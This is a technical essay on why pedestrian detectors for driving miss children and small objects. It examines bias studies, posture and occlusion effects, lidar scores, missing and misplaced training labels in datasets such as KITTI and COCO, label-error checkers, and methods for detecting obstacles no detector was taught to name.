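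The first version of the study also found that detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians more often than light-skinned ones. King's College London's press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), put the gap at just over 7.5 percent and gave the larger number of light-skinned people in training pictures as a major cause. In the later version, published in 2025 as *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the average gap was 0.44 percentage points and reversed, with detectors missing 30.15 percent of light-skinned pedestrians and 29.71 percent of dark-skinned ones, although the number of labelled people had not changed. The age gap barely changed between versions, from 19.67 points to 20.14. The skin-colour gap almost disappeared after the press release had attributed it to a shortage of training pictures, which is a reason to test the same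 explanation for children before accepting it.

Li and colleagues counted only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and hardly hidden, because age is difficult to judge otherwise. With the earlier example's camera, which has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, that excludes 1-metre children more than 20 metres away and 1.75-metre adults more than 35 metres away. The car in the earlier example, with the same brakes and half-second delay, needs about 19 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour and 34 metres from 70. The test therefore covers the stopping distance from 70 kilometres an hour for adults, but only from 50 for children. Children further away are smaller in the picture, so detectors probably miss even more of them.

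### An earlier test of 33 methods

Before Li and colleagues, Brandão's *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) compared 33 detection methods on the INRIA Person Dataset, a collection of photographs of people in streets and other urban places. Most of the methods predate modern neural networks, and only two were deep networks. Children made up 7 percent of the 589 people marked in the test photographs. Twenty-seven of the methods missed children more often than adults, including all of the 24 best. Those 24 missed children 1.4 times as often as adults, with an average gap of 7 percentage points.

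The agreement among all 24 methods is less conclusive than it sounds, because they were all tested on the same children, about 41 (7 percent of 589 people). Each child accounts for 2.4 points, so a 7-point gap amounts to three children. A few children who were hard to detect for reasons other than age could have produced the gap in every method. Li and colleagues largely removed that doubt by testing on 591 children from several collections. Brandão also acknowledged that one person had done the labelling and that the photographs did not show driving situations.

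### Too few examples or too few pixels

Brandão suspected three causes: the small number of children in the data, their size, and their more varied postures. The data has few children partly because there are fewer children than adults (18 percent of the French population was under 15 in 2018) and partly because they are at school when many of the pictures are taken. Privacy concerns, and possibly the law in some countries, make it hard to collect more pictures of them.

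Children are only 2.9 percent of the pedestrians labelled by Li and colleagues. In *Age Should Not Matter*, Kogure, Watabe and colleagues (2022) looked at 5,000 random boxes from a training collection of 8.7 million gathered from the web, and found a single child in 3.4 percent of them and a single adult in 53.7 percent. This shortage can make a network worse at detecting children because training adjusts the network to reduce its total error. If 3 percent of the examples are children, a network that gets every child wrong and every adult right already has a low total error, and learning to detect children would lower it only slightly.

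It is harder to show that this shortage causes the misses. To check the effect of unbalanced data, Li and colleagues removed up to 80 percent of the adults from the test pictures and computed the miss rates again. The gap remained, so it does not depend on how many adults were in the test. But the check does not show whether the training data causes the gap, because the detectors were not changed. The children's miss rates were identical in every version of the check because the same detectors were tested on the same children.

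Kogure and colleagues did change the training. They used SSD, an older detector that searches the whole picture in one pass, and trained it first on millions of web pictures and then on the INRIA collection, in which they had relabelled 2,672 adults and 321 children. In one experiment they added mirror images of the children to the training data. In another they trained on equal numbers of adults and children and varied the size to which SSD shrinks each picture before searching it. They ran each experiment three times, with a different setting for the first stage of training. All the miss rates they give for children are multiples of 1/52, so the test must have included 52 children, and the percentages convert to counts:

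| Training data and picture size | Children missed, of 52 (three runs) | Adults missed (three runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Original mixture, 300 pixels | 10, 10, 9 | 13.8%, 13.4%, 13.1% |
| Mirrored children added, 300 pixels | 10, 10, 8 | 12.6%, 12.1%, 10.7% |
| Equal numbers, 150 pixels | 9, 11, 11 | 14.9%, 15.2%, 14.1% |
| Equal numbers, 300 pixels | 8, 9, 9 | 14.1%, 14.6%, 14.7% |
| Equal numbers, 600 pixels | 8, 8, 8 | 14.4%, 13.9%, 13.4% |

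With the mirror images, the number of children missed stayed the same in two runs and fell by one in the third, while the miss rate for adults fell by 1.2 to 2.4 percentage points. Kogure and colleagues concluded that the imbalance in the data is not directly relevant to the gap between the miss rates for children and adults.

Mirrored copies are a poor test of that, however. A mirrored child has the same height, coat and posture as the original, so mirroring can't add crouching toddlers to a training set that has none. Many training programs flip pictures at random anyway, in which case the copies only give the same children more weight. The benefit to adults may have arisen because 119 of the 151 INRIA pictures with children also show adults, who were copied too if the program mirrored whole pictures. Finally, 52 children are too few to reveal a moderate improvement, since a real gain of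 4 percentage points would mean detecting only about two more of them.

Research on lidar detectors also suggests that new examples can help where copies of existing ones help little. Yang, Tu and colleagues (2026) write in *FOMO-3D* that showing a network its rare examples more often has had limited success, because the network still sees only the same few examples. Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023) report in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* that repeating rare objects and pasting them into other scenes helped with moderately rare classes such as bicycles, but not much with the rarest, such as strollers. When they trained their camera detector on additional pictures from outside the collection, the average score for the rarest classes rose from 16.9 to 23.5 out of 100. That average covers several classes, so it does not show how much detection of children improved.

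By contrast, the experiment with picture sizes led Kogure and colleagues to conclude that box size is a major cause of the gap. When they raised the picture size from 150 pixels to 600, the number of missed children fell from 9, 11 and 11 in the three runs to 8 in each, while the adults' miss rate changed by little more than a percentage point. The drop is in the direction expected from geometry, but it amounts to only one to three children.

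One result in the table, which Kogure and colleagues do not discuss, weakly supports the data explanation. At 300 pixels, the gap between children and adults was 4 to 6 points after training on the original mixture and 1 to 3 points after training on equal numbers of children and adults. The gap narrowed partly because the detector missed more adults after training on fewer of them, and it detected at most two more children in a run. Still, it did at least as well on children after training on a much smaller set of people, half of them children.

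Li and colleagues also lean towards size as the explanation. They point out that the boxes around children and around missed pedestrians are all less than about 400 pixels high and 200 wide. But the sample has 33 times as many adults as children, so the largest boxes would almost certainly belong to adults anyway.

Their 50-pixel minimum may also remove much of the difference in size. If people were spaced evenly along the road, half of the children counted on the 1,000-pixel camera would be within 10 metres and half of the adults within 17.5 metres. At those distances, a 1-metre child and a 1.75-metre adult are both 100 pixels tall, and their heights also match at any fraction other than half. Brandão used a similar subset of near, mostly visible people to separate the effect of age from that of small boxes. Real pedestrians are not evenly spaced, and a child is also narrower than an adult,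 so some difference in size must remain, but it would have to be large to explain a 20-point gap by itself. More likely, size in pixels and training data both contribute, and no experiment so far has been big enough to measure how much each contributes.

### Posture and hidden legs

Posture, the third suspected cause, has had a much larger test, though without data on age. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians, each more than 60 pixels tall, from 31 European cities. People had already marked each pedestrian's joints and noted which were hidden, so a program could determine whether the legs were together or apart and whether the arms were bent.

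With a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed people with straight legs close together 6.8 points more often than people with bent knees or legs apart. They missed people with straight arms 4.9 points more often than people with a bent arm. They also missed people seen from the side 3.0 points more often than people seen from the front, and 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind. This matters because someone crossing the road usually has their side to the car. The differences persisted among people more than 110 pixels tall, so small size does not explain them.

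This goes against part of Brandão's suspicion. If bent knees and spread legs help detection, a child who is running or playing should be easier to detect, and a child standing still at the kerb would be at greater risk. But most of the people in the "bent or apart" group were presumably adults walking. A crouching toddler would have been put in the same group despite looking very different, so the study doesn't show how well detectors find crouching children.

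Hidden body parts made a bigger difference than posture. The miss rate was higher by an average of 21.1 points when an ankle, knee or hip was hidden, 12.2 points for a wrist, elbow or shoulder, and 4.7 points for an eye, ear or the nose. These differences also reflect other body parts hidden at the same time. A parked car that hides someone's ankles often hides their knees too, whereas an eye may be hidden only because the person is looking away.

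Obstacles that hide pedestrians' legs are likely to make children harder to detect than adults, because the same obstacle covers more of a child's body. A 50-centimetre wall directly in front of a 1-metre child hides half of the child, but it would hide only 29 percent of a 1.75-metre adult. Li and colleagues left heavily hidden pedestrians out of their test, so their 20-point gap does not include this effect. The gap could well be wider on a street lined with parked cars.

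### An experiment that could separate the causes

To find out which cause matters most, researchers would have to change one at a time and hold the others fixed. Distance and pixel height are the hardest to separate because they change together in ordinary pictures. A child at 20 metres and an adult at 35 appear equally tall in the picture, but there is more haze in front of the adult, whose feet are also higher in the picture. Comparing children and adults at equal distance measures the extra risk to the child, while comparing them at equal pixel height removes the effect of size and shows how much the other causes add. Both comparisons need to match each child with an adult in the same posture, seen from the same side and hidden to the same degree.

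Researchers would need a separate experiment to test whether detectors miss children more often because the training data contains too few of them. They would train the same detector several times on the same total number of people, with children making up, say, 3, 10 and 50 percent, and raise the share by using different children rather than copies of the same ones. They would then test every version on the same pictures. If the gap between children and adults of equal pixel height closed as the share rose, a lack of examples would be the cause. If the detector found children and adults of equal pixel height equally often from the start, and missed children more often only at equal distance, the cause would be children's smaller size.

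Li and colleagues published their labels, so anyone could start by matching each of the 591 children with adults of the same pixel height in the same collection and recomputing the miss rate for each group. This would not require training a detector.

Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, argue that small collections of real photographs cannot separate the effects of such factors. They used Carla, a driving simulator that lets an experimenter change a pedestrian's body size or the density of the fog while keeping everything else the same. Their detector was DETR, a newer design that processes the whole image at once instead of one region at a time. They found that body size affected detection, and that the size of the effect depended on the mix of people in the scene.

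A simulator can hold posture and distance fixed, but its pedestrians are computer-generated, so a detector trained on photographs may miss a simulated child for reasons that don't apply to real children. Pathiraja and colleagues also used DETR without retraining it. It had already been trained on 262,465 people whose ages nobody had recorded, so they could not vary the share of children in the training data.

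### Newer detectors and lidar

The eight detectors in Li's study are older research models that use only cameras. But a newer design is not necessarily better at finding pedestrians. In the tests by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, the larger version of YOLOv12, released in 2025, missed 18.9 percent of pedestrians at the 0.25 threshold. An older design, Cascade R-CNN, missed 5.6 percent after training on pictures chosen for pedestrian detection.

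For lidar, the best figures come from Ma and colleagues, who tested a range of detectors on nuScenes, a driving dataset that labels children separately from adults. They report *average precision*, a score from 0 to 100 that combines misses and false alarms over all confidence thresholds. CenterPoint, a widely used lidar detector, scored 81.2 on adults and 0.1 on children. After they improved it and combined it with a camera detector, it scored 89.2 on adults and 32.1 on children.

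The lidar detector may have detected more children than its score of 0.1 suggests, because the test counts a child as missed if the detector labels the child as an adult, even though a car would brake for either. The paper also gives a more lenient score, which puts the combined system at 44.7 on children, but the leniency applies only to the opposite mistake, labelling an adult as a child. Neither score measures how many children were not detected under any label.

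The combined system scored 37.0 on children within 30 metres and 1.5 beyond that, while its score for adults fell only from 90.2 to 63.9. It scored 43.9 on children who returned many laser points and 14.0 on those who returned few. The number of points therefore matters a great deal, as geometry suggests, but the system still scored far lower on children with many points than on adults with few (80.1). Some of that remaining difference must come from confusing children with adults, and some may come from the scarcity of children in the training data.

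The standard nuScenes test would not reveal any of this. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022), the forerunner of this work, points out that the test groups adults, children, police officers and construction workers into one class called "pedestrian". Adults are so numerous that they largely determine the class's score, so a detector can score well even if it does badly on children.

Some researchers have begun to build detectors and image collections specifically for children. For *LTV-YOLO*, Jirjees, Ikram and colleagues (2026) recorded about 10,000 thermal pictures in which half of the labelled pedestrians were children. Their detector scored 91 percent on this collection, and four standard detectors trained on the same pictures scored 81 to 85 percent. All five scored between 96 and 99 percent on two public collections of thermal pictures. The lower scores on the new collection may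 mean that children are harder to detect, but the collections also differ in other ways, and the scores combine children and adults. The new detector also loses detail because it shrinks each picture from 640 pixels wide to 140 to run fast on a small on-board computer. With the 24-degree lens they used, a 1-metre child at 50 metres is then only about 7 pixels tall.

In *No Pedestrian Left Behind*, Aly and ElAarag (2026) designed a system that keeps traffic lights green longer for people who need more time to cross. They rejected three well-known pedestrian datasets because none labels children, elderly people or wheelchair users, and chose a smaller one that does. The best of five detectors, a version of YOLOv12 they trained on this dataset, still missed about 26 percent of the people in these groups. They then simulated 10,000 crossings to estimate the system's benefit, but the simulation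 included no children, only adults, elderly people and wheelchair users.

Other specialised work includes *Enhancing YOLOv11n for Reliable Child Detection in Noisy Surveillance Footage* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) describes a camera system for detecting children at workplaces and gives the difficulty of detecting them as a reason for dedicated tuning. Such projects may produce the varied pictures of children that general collections lack. Their scores do not replace a direct comparison of miss rates, for which the figures from Li and colleagues are still the best available.

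### From single pictures to cars

The 26 percent miss rate applies to single pictures and can't be read as the share of children a car would miss, because the car takes many pictures as it approaches and the child grows larger in each. Misses in successive pictures are not independent, however. The pictures show the same child in the same coat in front of the same hedge, so whatever caused a miss in the first is likely to cause one in the next. If misses were independent, Faster R-CNN would miss the same child nine times in a row, enough for the tracker described earlier to lose an object, only about once in 180,000 attempts. Tests on single pictures don't measure how long a run of misses lasts, which determines whether the car brakes in time.

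The study tested no commercial systems, and carmakers do not publish the details of theirs. Commercial cars may also use lidar, radar and their own training data. Jie Zhang, one of Li's co-authors, said in the King's College London press release that carmakers usually build on the same open-source systems, so "we can be quite sure" that theirs have the same problem. The study does not show this, but it is a reasonable suspicion. Most of what is known about robotaxis' record with children comes from internal findings at one company, Cruise.

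## Checks of training labels: missing, misplaced and wrong

The people who label a detector's training pictures also overlook some objects. If an annotator leaves out a toddler at the kerb, the training program treats the toddler as part of the street and adjusts the detector to give such figures a lower score. Researchers who relabelled well-known collections found thousands of omissions, most of them small objects. It is much less certain how many of a detector's misses result from these omissions.

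### How an unlabelled child lowers the score

Training programs work by reducing a *loss*, a number that is large when the detector's answer differs from the label. Many detectors, YOLOv8 among them, use a formula called binary cross-entropy. If the detector gives a box a score of p for "person", then

loss = −ln(p) if the labels show a person there

loss = −ln(1 − p) if they do not

If the program gives a crouching toddler a score of 0.4, the loss is 0.92 when the toddler is labeled, and the program reduces it by raising the score. When the label is missing, the loss is 0.51 and the program lowers the score to reduce it.

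The strength of the push also follows from the formula. The detector computes p from a raw score z, as p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), and the slope of the loss with respect to z is p − 1 with a label and p without one. Training moves z a little way against the slope. If each step is half the slope, one step takes the toddler from 0.40 to 0.47 with a label and from 0.40 to 0.35 without. For a toddler who scores 0.9, a missing label produces a loss of 2.30 and a push on z more than twice as strong, so training corrects the detector hardest where it was most clearly right. (In practice the program changes the network's weights and not z itself, so the correction carries over to other figures that look similar.)

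A single omission hardly matters if most similar figures have labels. But suppose a collection contains many crouching toddlers that look alike to the detector, and the annotators labelled only 40 percent of them. Training then raises the detector's score, p, in proportion to 0.4 × (1 − p) and lowers it in proportion to 0.6 × p, so the score settles at 0.4. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the detector misses all of these toddlers, although its training included plenty of labelled examples. If the annotators had labelled 60 percent, the score would settle at 0.6 and the detector would report them all. Real toddlers vary, so the change is more gradual, but a detector can tolerate many scattered omissions and still fail on one type of object that annotators usually skip.

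### Misplaced boxes, wrong classes and deliberate gaps

When an object is small, a misplaced box can harm training as much as a missing one, because an error of a few pixels is enough to fail the overlap test. If an annotator draws a distant child's 8-pixel-wide box 3 pixels too far to one side, its overlap score with the true box is only 0.45. A training program that requires 0.5 will therefore treat a candidate box placed exactly on the child as background, and reward one shifted by the same 3 pixels.

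A wrong class usually matters less. If the annotator labels the child "cyclist", training lowers the "person" score and raises the "cyclist" score, but the detector still learns that something is there.

Annotators also leave objects out on purpose. When they cannot separate the people in a distant crowd, they may mark the whole area as a region to ignore. The training program then computes no loss there, and the test counts neither hits nor misses. The detector learns nothing from these people, which is better than learning that they are background. But if the training program reads only the object boxes, it treats the whole region as background.

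A labelling rule that excludes small figures can do more harm than accidental omissions. The labelling guidelines for KITTI, a widely used collection of street pictures from 2012, set a minimum height of 25 pixels. On a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1-metre child falls below that height beyond 40 metres and a 1.75-metre adult beyond 70. If annotators follow such a rule and don't mark the unlabelled figures as regions to ignore, the detector learns to report adults between 40 and 70 metres away and to treat the children beside them as background. The rule leaves no labelled figures of that size to counteract this, whereas accidental omissions would leave some.

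### Labelling four collections again

The largest check so far is *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026). It used 5,000 hours of paid crowdwork to re-annotate two datasets of street scenes, KITTI and Cityscapes, and two of everyday scenes, COCO and Pascal VOC.

They divided the job into small tasks. Three people in turn looked through each picture for one class of object and put a dot on everything that might belong to it, including doubtful cases. Each could see the earlier dots and had only to add what was missing. Two people then drew or corrected a tight box around each dot. At least 11 people said what each box contained, or that they could not tell, and their votes gave a probability for each class. Many objects, especially unclear ones, received 22 votes or more. Experts removed duplicate boxes, and a program corrected for people's tendency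 to accept whatever class the screen suggested. An object entered the new labels if one class had a probability above 0.5. (For the training part of Cityscapes, the annotators kept the original boxes and only looked for additions. For COCO, they covered the 5,000 validation pictures.)

| Collection | Original labels | New labels | Missing boxes, everything visible | Missing boxes, clear objects at least 40 pixels high |
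|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | 22,710 (57.4%) | 961 (2.4%) |
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | 16,219 (44.1%) | 2,685 (7.3%) |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | 3,654 (11.6%) | 761 (2.4%) |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | 5,249 (8.4%) | 2,229 (3.6%) |

The percentages are the number of missing boxes divided by the number of original labels, and "clear" means that one class had a probability of at least 0.8. Much of COCO's total comes from its rule that one box may cover a whole group. The number of labelled carrots in the validation pictures rose from 371 to 2,039.

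Wrong classes were rare, at 0.1 to 2.6 percent of the original labels, but misplaced boxes were common, at 18.1 percent in KITTI and 21.0 percent in COCO. Among clear objects at least 40 pixels high, misplaced boxes outnumbered missing ones in every dataset except Cityscapes. Some of the boxes counted as misplaced are really missing labels, because the study counts an object as misplaced if its new box has no match but partly overlaps any original box. An unlabelled child holding the hand of a labelled adult could be counted as misplaced.

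The new labels are better than the old ones but still incomplete. Three experts searched 600 random KITTI pictures and found that the original labels lacked 41.5 percent of visible objects and the new ones 11.6 percent. For Cityscapes, the figures were 11.1 and 3.8 percent. The re-annotation also left out 849 boxes that the original KITTI labels contained, of which 594 proved worth keeping on review. Across the four collections, such boxes were mostly small, so even three people looking for small objects one after another overlook some of them.

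### Why KITTI's figure is both 57.4 and 2.4 percent

Two things separate the figures: the size of the objects that count, and how sure the annotators had to be. A third, KITTI's "don't care" regions, affects what either figure means for training. KITTI's makers used these regions to mark areas in which they had not labelled the objects, such as distant rows of cars. The new annotators labelled everything in them. Adding up the counts that Penquitt and colleagues give for the two parts of KITTI shows the effect of each condition:

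| Missing boxes that count | Whole picture | Outside "don't care" regions |
|---|---|---|
| Any height | 22,710 (57.4%) | 6,650 (16.8%) |
| At least 25 pixels high | 4,530 (11.4%) | 1,865 (4.7%) |
| At least 40 pixels high | 1,179 (3.0%) | 545 (1.4%) |
| At least 40 pixels high and clear | 961 (2.4%) | 397 (1.0%) |

The 57.4 percent measures how far KITTI is from labelling everything a person can see. About 80 percent of those missing boxes are less than 25 pixels high, and 71 percent are in "don't care" regions, so KITTI's makers knowingly left out most of them. The 2.4 percent comes closer to measuring mistakes, although more than half of those 961 objects are in "don't care" regions too. It also makes the labels look slightly more complete than they are, because it divides the number of large missing objects by the number of all original labels, large and small.

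The right-hand column matters most for training. A program that skips the "don't care" regions still treats 6,650 real objects as background, and 72 percent of them are less than 25 pixels high. A program that doesn't skip those regions treats all 22,710 objects as background. Either way, the training examples a detector gets from KITTI are mostly correct for large objects, but many are wrong for small ones.

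The original labels missed people close to the ground especially often. The number of labelled pedestrians rose by 64 percent, from 4,487 to 7,381, while the number of labelled sitting people more than quadrupled, from 222 to 1,030. The study did not count children separately, so it cannot show whether annotators overlook them more often than adults. This is likely because children are smaller, and it would add to the problem that they make up only a small share of the people in such datasets.

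An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), examined KITTI's pedestrians more closely. It used 1,497 pictures with 896 labelled pedestrians and collected an average of 48 answers on each possible pedestrian. Its main result is that at least 18 percent of the labels were missing or inaccurate. This figure counts only pedestrians who were at least 25 pixels high, outside the "don't care" regions and clearly recognisable. Of these, 97 had no label and 109 had a badly placed one, and 206 ÷ (206 + 896) is 18.7 percent. More than half of the errors are therefore misplaced boxes, some of which belong to a labelled neighbour. "At least" is too strong, because the same calculation gives 12.6 percent for pedestrians at least 40 pixels high, though it gives 49 percent when everything visible counts.

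The 2025 study also tried cheaper ways of correcting labels. When 11 people answered only one question about each box, whether it showed a pedestrian, their answers introduced several hundred new errors. Low-quality relabelling of this kind added more errors than it removed.

### How automatic checkers work

Relabelling a large collection by hand is expensive, so developers use programs to pick out labels for a person to recheck. Most of these programs run a detector over the labelled pictures and compare its boxes with the ones people drew. A confident detection with no matching label suggests that the labeller missed an object, while a label that the detector scores near zero suggests a box drawn around nothing. The program ranks these disagreements, and a person reviews the ones at the top.

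*Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (Schubert, Kahl and colleagues, 2023) sorts labels by their training loss, highest first. It proves that, under certain assumptions, the loss separates correct labels from wrong ones. Suppose there are five classes and annotators choose a wrong one at random 10 percent of the time. A well-trained network then gives the right class a score of about 0.9 and each wrong class about 0.025. The loss is 0.11 for a correct label and 3.7 for a wrong one, so the wrong labels come first.

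The proof assumes that labelling errors are random and don't depend on what the picture shows, but omissions of small objects do depend on it. In the example of the crouching toddlers, annotators labelled 40 percent of them, and the detector's score settled at 0.4. An unlabelled toddler then has a loss of 0.51 and a correctly labelled one a loss of 0.92, so the checker would rank the correct labels as more suspicious than the omissions. This happens because the detector has learned the annotators' pattern of omissions, so the loss no longer marks them as errors.

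Tests on real datasets are consistent with this. Among the 200 KITTI boxes with the highest loss, Schubert and colleagues found 96 label errors, none of them missing labels. Most were boxes with no visible object in them, often because the object had passed behind something such as a bus. The equivalent list for COCO contained one missing label. When they restricted the list to detections that did not overlap any human label, they found 125 missing labels.

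A checker also can't find a label error if the detector proposes no box for the object. The 2025 study by Penquitt and colleagues used two detectors to look for 330 known label errors among clear pedestrians at least 25 pixels high. YOLOX proposed boxes for 186 of them and Cascade R-CNN for 260, so even perfect sorting would have missed 44 percent of the errors with YOLOX and 21 percent with Cascade R-CNN. When smaller and less obvious pedestrians were included, the share missed rose to as much as 66 percent. According to the paper, both detectors rarely propose small boxes because their training data contained few small objects.

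The 2026 study repeated the test on all of KITTI's classes. Cascade R-CNN, trained on KITTI's own labels, proposed boxes for 95 percent of the clear errors at least 40 pixels high, but for only 62 percent of all errors. Grounding DINO, which searches for whatever a text names and was not trained on those labels, proposed boxes for nearly all the errors. This suggests that an outside detector avoids some of the blind spots. But it also produced several times as many boxes, and fewer than 2 in 100 pointed to a real error. Keeping only its more confident suggestions raised the share that were right to 57 percent, but reduced the share of errors it found to 62 percent. In the main test, this simple sorting by confidence beat the more elaborate methods on all four collections. Sorting by loss did much worse on KITTI, where 21 percent of its suggestions were right and it found 25 percent of the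 errors.

Bad labels may not be the only reason that checkers overlook small objects, since these are hard for any detector to find. Whatever the cause, someone cleaning a dataset is left with a checker that misses distant children while finding cars that are easy to see.

Recordings offer extra evidence because a real object persists from one moment to the next. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes a checker that follows a lidar detector's boxes through successive scans. It ranks an unlabelled object high on its list of possible errors if the object keeps a plausible volume and speed. The checker was tested on 46 scenes from a driving dataset published by the ride-hailing company Lyft. A search by hand found errors in 32 of the scenes, and the checker's first ten suggestions for each of those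 32 included at least one error. About 69 percent of these suggestions were right, compared with 39 percent for a simpler rule sorted by confidence.

Measuring how many errors such a checker misses is harder. Kang and colleagues could do this for only one 15-second scene from their own recordings, where the checker found 18 of 24 unlabelled objects (75 percent). In those recordings it also found a motorcycle near the car that was in view for less than a second and that both the labelling company and an internal audit had missed. But the checker drops any object that appears in only one or two scans, and it ranks inconsistent detections low, so a box 15 centimetres high that lidar beams hit for a few scans and then pass over would probably stay unlabelled.

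### Marking detectors and training them

Label errors affect a detector's test score even if the detector was not trained on those labels. Suppose a set of test pictures shows 120 people, of whom annotators labelled 100. A detector finds 90 of the labelled people and 15 of the unlabelled ones. Its measured miss rate is 10 percent, and the 15 unlabelled people it found are counted as false alarms. In fact, it missed 15 of 120 people, or 12.5 percent, and raised no false alarms. A developer who trusted the test might raise the confidence threshold to reduce the false alarms, which could make the detector miss more people.

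Penquitt and colleagues tested six detectors on both sets of labels to measure how much the scores changed. On COCO, the best detector's average precision fell from 56.9 to 52.1, and the only changes in ranking were swaps between adjacent detectors. Results on Pascal VOC were similar. On Cityscapes, scores rose by 2 to 10 points, perhaps in part because the new labels leave out doubtful objects. The researchers conclude that label quality mainly affects the scores and leaves the rankings largely stable.

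KITTI is the exception. Three detectors trained on its original labels took the top three places on those labels, with scores of 65 to 79, but scored only about 27 on the new ones. Grounding DINO's score rose from 29.2 to 39.4, moving it from fourth place to first. Missing labels for small objects explain only part of this, because the original leader's score for large objects also fell, from 80.2 to 44.4. The two sets of annotators may have drawn boxes differently. In the 2025 study, some annotators drew the box around a half-hidden person's whole body and others only around the visible part.

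None of this shows that a detector trained on better labels would miss fewer objects. The 2026 study also compared three detectors trained on the new labels with the same designs trained on the old ones. On KITTI, training on the new labels raised average precision by 28 to 34 points when measured against the new labels, but lowered it by 36 to 44 points when measured against the old ones. Each detector did best on the kind of labels it had learned from. On Cityscapes, where the two sets of labels differ less, training on the new labels added 0.4 to 1.5 points when measured against the new labels and changed the scores by less than a point when measured against the old ones. According to the paper, an independent comparison would need a third set of labels or a different task. Average precision also combines misses with false alarms, so even the gains can't be converted into a number of objects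 found.

Schubert and colleagues cite two studies, by Wu and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, that removed labels before training and found that detectors stayed reasonably accurate. In their own experiment, Schubert and colleagues randomly altered 20 percent of the labels in BDD100K, a driving dataset. They deleted a quarter of these and moved, misnamed or transplanted the rest. The scores of two detectors fell by only 1.8 and 3.9 points.

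This tolerance may arise partly because some detectors, including Faster R-CNN, train on a random sample of the background in each picture and so skip many unlabelled objects. If the program in the earlier example trained on every labelled toddler but only a quarter of the unlabelled ones, the score would settle at 0.73 instead of 0.4, well above the threshold.

The random deletions also removed about 5 percent of the labels from every kind of object, from large cars to distant pedestrians. That left about 95 percent, and a score that settles near 0.95 causes no misses. KITTI's omissions fall mainly on objects a few pixels high, and too few of these may be labelled to keep their scores above the threshold. A closer test would delete labels by object size, train the same detector with and without the deleted labels, and count how many small pedestrians each version misses at the same rate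 of false alarms.

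## Benchmarks of small objects that detectors were never taught to name

Better labels help only with objects that have a class. Street detectors usually learn a fixed list of classes, and nobody can list everything that falls off a lorry. Networks that assign a class to every pixel (*semantic segmentation*) have the same problem. Many are trained on only the 19 classes of Cityscapes, so they must label a fallen exhaust pipe as road, pavement or something else on the list. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows such a network confidently labelling a tiger in a street picture as a person. Researchers have therefore developed ways to detect an obstacle without naming it.

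### Does the patch lie flat or stand up?

Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016), in *Lost and Found*, used two cameras mounted 21 centimetres apart. The closer a point is, the more it shifts between their two pictures:

shift in pixels = focal length in pixels × gap between the cameras ÷ distance

Their focal length was 2,300 pixels, so a point 20 metres away shifts by 24.2 pixels. An upright surface is equally far away at its top and bottom, so all its rows shift by the same amount. On a flat road, higher rows show ground that is further away, so they shift less.

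Suppose the cameras are 1.2 metres above the road, and a patch of the picture about six pixels high might show an object 5 centimetres tall at 20 metres. If the object is there, the top and bottom rows of the patch both shift by 24.2 pixels. If the patch shows only road, the top row shows ground 20.9 metres away and shifts by 23.1 pixels. The program has to detect this difference of about one pixel. At 50 metres, the difference for the same object is 0.4 pixels.

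For each patch, the program finds the best-fitting plane within 25 degrees of horizontal and the best-fitting plane within 45 degrees of upright. It uses each plane to predict where the pixels of one picture should appear in the other, and adds up the squared differences in brightness. If the upright plane fits better by a set margin, the program marks the patch as an obstacle. Because it tests each patch separately, it doesn't need a model of the whole road, which is a common source of errors in ground removal. It needs visible texture, though, because every plane fits a blank patch equally well.

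Pinggera and colleagues report that the method can detect objects 5 centimetres tall at 20 metres with few false alarms. Across all the test objects, however, it marked only about 40 percent of an object's area on average, at a setting that produced three false obstacle segments per picture. In one scene, the method and all those compared with it missed a squared timber because it was too low. Stereo cameras with lenses closer together or with less magnification have a shorter range. *Depth and Image Fusion for Road Obstacle Detection Using Stereo Camera* (2025) gives a limit of 10 to 15 metres for two off-the-shelf stereo cameras.

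### Pixels that fit no known class

*Anomaly segmentation* needs only one camera. It scores every pixel by how poorly the known classes explain it. The simplest score is one minus the highest class probability. If the network is 98 percent sure that a pixel shows road, the score is 0.02. If it gives a pixel on the exhaust pipe 55 percent for road and 25 percent for pavement, the score is 0.45, and a threshold of 0.3 would mark the pipe as an anomaly. But if the network is 98 percent sure that the pipe is road, the method misses it, which happens often. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) tested the method on obstacles lying on roads and measured an average precision of only 15.7 out of 100.

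One remedy is to paste objects from everyday photographs into street pictures and train the network to make uncertain predictions about them. A method trained with such objects scored 85.1 in the same test. In *LARAD*, Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) argue that pasting trains a network to detect unfamiliar textures, so it may miss a traffic cone in the lane because its training pictures showed many cones at the roadside. They instead made about 6,000 training pictures by moving familiar background objects onto the road.

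PixOOD, one of the leading methods, needs no examples of strange objects. De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* that it divides the picture into patches and, for each patch and class, measures how strongly a classifier assigns the patch to the class and how much the patch differs from the nearest of 1,000 typical examples. It uses both measurements to calculate what share of ordinary patches of that class are at least as unusual as this one. If a patch fits "road" best, but only 1 percent of ordinary road patches are at least as unusual, its anomaly score is 0.99.

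### Filled space and free text

*Occupancy prediction* divides the space around the vehicle into blocks, and a network estimates whether each block is filled. The network can mark a block containing an exhaust pipe as filled without having a category for exhaust pipes. Small objects are still a problem, because a 15-centimetre cube takes up about 5 percent of a block 40 centimetres on a side, and a block at ground level may also contain road. Blocks of 10 centimetres would suit the cube better, but the same space would contain 64 times as many. Developers commonly derive the training examples from lidar scans, so if the beams pass over a small object, the network may learn that the space it occupies is empty.

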